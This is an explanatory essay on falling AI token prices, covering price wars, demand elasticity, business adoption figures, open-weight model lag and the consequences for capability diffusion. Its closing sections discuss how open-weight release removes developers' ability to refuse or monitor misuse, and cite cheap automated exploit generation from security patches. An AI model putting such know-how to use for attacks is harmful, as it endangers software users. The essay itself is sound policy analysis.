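The evidence that falling margins drove the price drops is mixed. Epoch AI looked for signs of this and found no clear ones. Du found that the trend in prices changed most sharply in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and DeepSeek began selling its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens. Du interprets the change as the start of a price war. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Du searched for the date with the sharpest change and then reported its statistical significance as if that date had been chosen in advance.

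The pricing of reasoning models is better evidence of high margins. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and in early 2025 DeepSeek offered its reasoning model, R1, for $0.55. The companies' costs are unlikely to have differed by that much, so o1's price probably included a large premium for being first. Appenzeller had noted a few months earlier that o1's output tokens cost $60 per million, the same as GPT-3's at launch.

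## Have cheaper tokens spread AI capabilities more widely?

Cheaper tokens have made older AI capabilities affordable to far more people. They have also let the biggest spenders buy more, and a few firms still account for most business spending on AI. For a typical company, price no longer seems to be the main obstacle to using AI.

### More buyers and bigger purchases

When a technology gets cheaper, more people can afford what used to be expensive, and those who could already afford it can buy something better. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call these the access effect and the performance effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money invested in training it. As f improves over time, a given level of performance takes less money to reach, and a given investment buys more performance.

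Pilz and colleagues analyzed the cost of training, not the price of tokens. In one of their examples, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, also a fall of more than 99%. In their model, the company with the largest budget reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can afford it too. By then the largest company has reached newer capabilities, because the same improvements also helped its latest models.

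Buying tokens is easier than training a model. A student with $10 can usually use the same model as a bank, but can't buy as many tokens.

The table shows what $1,000 bought from OpenAI at blended prices, using the company's estimate of 2,500 book pages per million tokens.

| Model | On sale from | Tokens for $1,000 | Book pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | 50 million | 125,000 |
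| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 3.8 billion | 9.5 million |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 38 million | 95,000 |

Someone who was satisfied with text-davinci-003 could get the 50 million tokens that had cost $1,000 from GPT-4o mini for about $13, so more people could afford that level of capability. Someone who still had $1,000 to spend could instead buy o1-preview, which was much better at mathematics and programming than anything OpenAI sold in 2022. The $1,000 bought fewer tokens than before, and many were used for reasoning that the customer never saw, but no model on sale two years earlier could reason as well.

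Reasoning models also let people pay for better answers as well as more of them, because a model often does better when it reasons for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that people had become used to getting the same quality of AI help for about a dollar a day, however rich they were. OpenAI was already charging 10 times as much for access to the version that used the most computation per answer.

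A large budget doesn't always help. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing and smaller developers catch up. Pilz and colleagues expect better models to remain valuable in trading and litigation, where a slight advantage over a rival can be worth a great deal.

### From $50,000 to $500

In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI's February 2026 article on inference costs (the costs of running a model), the first AI system that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If costs fall 10-fold a year, the same job will cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The buyer might be a government department at first and a graduate student two years later.

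The example uses the fast end of Epoch AI's range of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At 5-fold, the job would still cost $2,000 after two years. Epoch AI's later study, by Roodman and Bye, found an average of 13-fold, so 10-fold no longer looks especially fast. But these rates come from benchmarks, where distilled models do disproportionately well. Epoch AI warns that such models seem more brittle in general, and that below some size a model may be unable to do long, varied jobs however well it is trained. The price of copying a web interface could therefore fall more slowly than the price of answering a science question.

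Ord is more concerned about the first price. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) examines reinforcement learning, which trains models to reason by rewarding correct answers. In one comparison, it let a model make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long as before, and most of the improvement came from that extra length. The early reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than the models they were built on. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it has to pay for the longer reasoning every time someone asks a question.

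Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that using 100 times more computation per question raises the score on the AIME mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same gain from more reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more training computation. If he is right, extra training will soon cost developers too much, and new capabilities will depend mainly on spending more on each answer.

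Epoch AI's article, a reply to this essay, objects that the 10,000-fold estimate rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on one axis, and that training methods have probably improved since. Its main argument is that a new capability's high price doesn't last. This is convincing for any particular capability, but Ord's concern remains, because the newest capability can be expensive every year even if last year's has become cheap. Interconnects, a newsletter that covers open-weight models, similarly says that the cost of a task collapses once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

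The newest AI capabilities can cost more than human labor. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord used a chart from METR, which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. He divided each model's cost by the hours a human would need. At their cheapest, models cost between $0.40 and $40 per human hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities: OpenAI's o3 reached $350 per human hour on tasks that would take a person an hour and a half, and still failed half of them.

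Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially, but the evidence is weaker than that. The chart covers few models, and METR seems to have estimated the costs of the OpenAI models from those of o1, an unusually expensive one. The hourly figures are also probably too high, because the chart shows what models achieve under a spending limit per task, and many successful attempts cost much less than the limit.

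### What buyers did with lower prices

OpenAI says its API handled about 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 and 6 billion in 2025, a 30-fold rise. The API's volume kept growing in 2026. SemiAnalysis, an AI industry research firm, reported in August that Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was serving over 40 trillion tokens a day. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, which implies that OpenAI was handling about 14 billion tokens a minute.

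Prices fell steeply over the same period, but this doesn't show that lower prices caused the growth in traffic. Models also improved, more developers learned to use them, and reasoning models and agents began to use many more tokens per task. Any of these changes would have raised traffic even if prices had stayed the same.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. A price cut leaves total spending roughly unchanged if the elasticity is 1, and raises it if the elasticity is higher. People who expect total spending on AI to rise as prices fall often cite the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount consumed.

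Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy tokens from many companies. They compared companies that sold access to the same open-weight model on the same day, because better models are both more expensive and more popular, which would distort a comparison across models. Their preferred estimate is 1.11, so a 10% price cut would raise the number of tokens sold by about 12% and revenue by about 1%. The standard error is 0.22, too large to show whether the true elasticity is above or below 1.

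The elasticity for the whole market is almost certainly lower. When one host cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other hosts, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also sends some traffic to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. They allow that the response could be larger over several years, since firms need time to find uses for AI.

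Buyers also passed up large discounts. Open-weight models were 87% to 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens at the start and end of 2025. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the share stayed below 30%, but their detailed figures show that it was 45% in August. They suggest that benchmarks miss some differences in quality, or that buyers worry about privacy and customer support.

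As prices fell, many buyers chose better models instead of spending less. The lowest price for a model at GPT-4's level fell about 1,000-fold in two years, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid for input tokens stayed close to $1 per million throughout 2025. Over that year, the capability score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index of eight benchmarks.

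Few of them paid for the best models, though. In December 2025 the top models scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. The models used for programming had the highest average score (0.51), while those used for translation averaged 0.32 and cost only $0.17 per million input tokens. A cheap model is apparently good enough for translation. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, and programming makes up almost half of its recent traffic, so these averages don't describe AI users in general.

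### Is price still the main barrier?

In 2026 the average price that businesses paid began to fall as well. The Fortune article *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported figures from Ramp, which manages corporate spending. Ramp's customers paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and $0.68 by early September, a fall of 41%. OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and Anthropic had also announced cuts.

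Customers were also choosing cheaper models. The share of tokens from frontier models fell from 53% to 45% in about a month. Ramp's economist told Fortune that companies were setting defaults that steered employees from frontier models to mid-priced ones. This was a change from 2025, when OpenRouter's customers had used lower prices to trade up.

Part of the fall in the average price comes from changes in what customers buy, not from price cuts. *The AI boom has a new complication*, an Axios article (Phillips, 2026), quotes an OpenRouter executive who points to the growing use of agents. Much of what agents send is discounted cached input, so the average price per token falls even if list prices stay the same. Others quoted in the article credit a shift to open-weight models. That shift probably explains little of the fall in what Ramp's customers pay, because Ramp's index covers only OpenAI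 and Anthropic, and only 3.6% of those customers used open-source or Chinese models.

Phillips also reports that Ramp's customers used more tokens in August and September while their spending stayed flat. An elasticity of about 1 would produce this pattern, although the models and tasks were also changing.

The latest adoption figures suggest that most businesses not yet paying for AI are held back by something other than price. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of Ramp's business customers paid for AI in October. The share rose by 0.66 percentage points in September and 1 point in October, while the average price per token dropped 21% in about a month. If many firms had been waiting for lower prices, the share should have risen more, though such a short period can't settle the question. Ramp's customers are not a representative sample of American firms,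 so the national share could be quite different.

Businesses' spending on AI is uneven. The median firm in Ramp's data spends $16.32 per employee per month, which is negligible next to a salary. Firms in the top 1% spend a median of $10,200, or 625 times as much, and they provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses. Most of them are in technology, finance and technical services.

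Kharazian finds that heavy spending isn't spreading beyond these sectors. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, so many other firms may not have found a use for AI as valuable as writing code. Customer service is the main exception. Its share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Low prices probably helped, because a support chatbot has many conversations that are each worth little, and cheap, fast models can handle them.

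Price matters more to firms that already use AI heavily, so they steer their staff to cheaper models. Frontier models still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than the month before. These figures exclude people who use free chatbots, who never see a token price. Cheap models reach these people too, by lowering the cost of offering a free service.

### How long can developers restrict a capability?

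The access effect also applies to dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or designing biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues expect the developers with the most computing power to discover most of these first. A developer can then limit its model to trusted customers, but this no longer contains the capability once another developer's cheaper model reaches the same level. Governments and developers have until then to test the capability, share what they learn and prepare defences.

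If the first AI system to match human workers costs more to run than their wages, Ord argues, the high price could also give researchers time to study it before it transforms the economy. In Epoch AI's example, the price would fall 100-fold within two years, so that time would be short.

On general tests, the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks models can complete. Mozilla, which favours open models, also found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one, a much smaller discount than Demirer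 and colleagues had measured across the market.

The gap is wider on some other tests. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months when the questions are public but 8 to 10 months when they are private. The second figure is probably more accurate, because private questions are much less likely to leak into training data. In cyber capabilities, which matter more for safety than most, the best open-weight model matched closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

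Most people can't run the largest open-weight models at home. Smaller models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year, according to an August 2025 estimate listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. The page lists no newer estimate, so the current lag could be different.

### What happens to control and defence?

A company that sells a model through an API can refuse requests, monitor customers and close accounts. It keeps these powers when tokens get cheaper, although abuse gets cheaper too. If it publishes the model's weights, it loses them permanently. Companies that host open-weight models can still screen requests, but Demirer and colleagues counted 90 hosts by late 2025, with more than 20 offering some of the same models. A customer refused by one host can try another or run the model privately without monitoring.

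The cost of running an open-weight model then becomes one of the few remaining limits on misuse. Ord noted in early 2025 that if such models needed enormous computation for each task, they would be less useful and less dangerous. Cost is already a weak limit in some areas. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. An organised criminal group can afford that, and the cost will probably fall.

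Falling prices also weaken rules based on how much computation a developer used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Ord offers a rule of thumb for how computation at the time of use can substitute for training:

effective training = training + 0.7 × extra inference

Each term is measured in powers of ten. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold, could therefore perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much computation per task. That would cost about 10,000 times as much per task at a constant price per token, but only about 100 times the original cost after a 100-fold price fall. Ord adds that many methods stop improving a model's answers long before this point, though developers were quickly finding better ones.

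Defenders benefit from low prices too. A software company can afford to check far more of its code for flaws, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to find weaknesses before attackers do. A developer with more computing power can also run more copies of a model, even if its model is no better than the attackers'. But the advantage varies by field. In biology, a stronger model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped to design, so Pilz and colleagues also recommend controls on physical supplies, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In software, cheap tokens help defenders find and write fixes, but users still have to install them.
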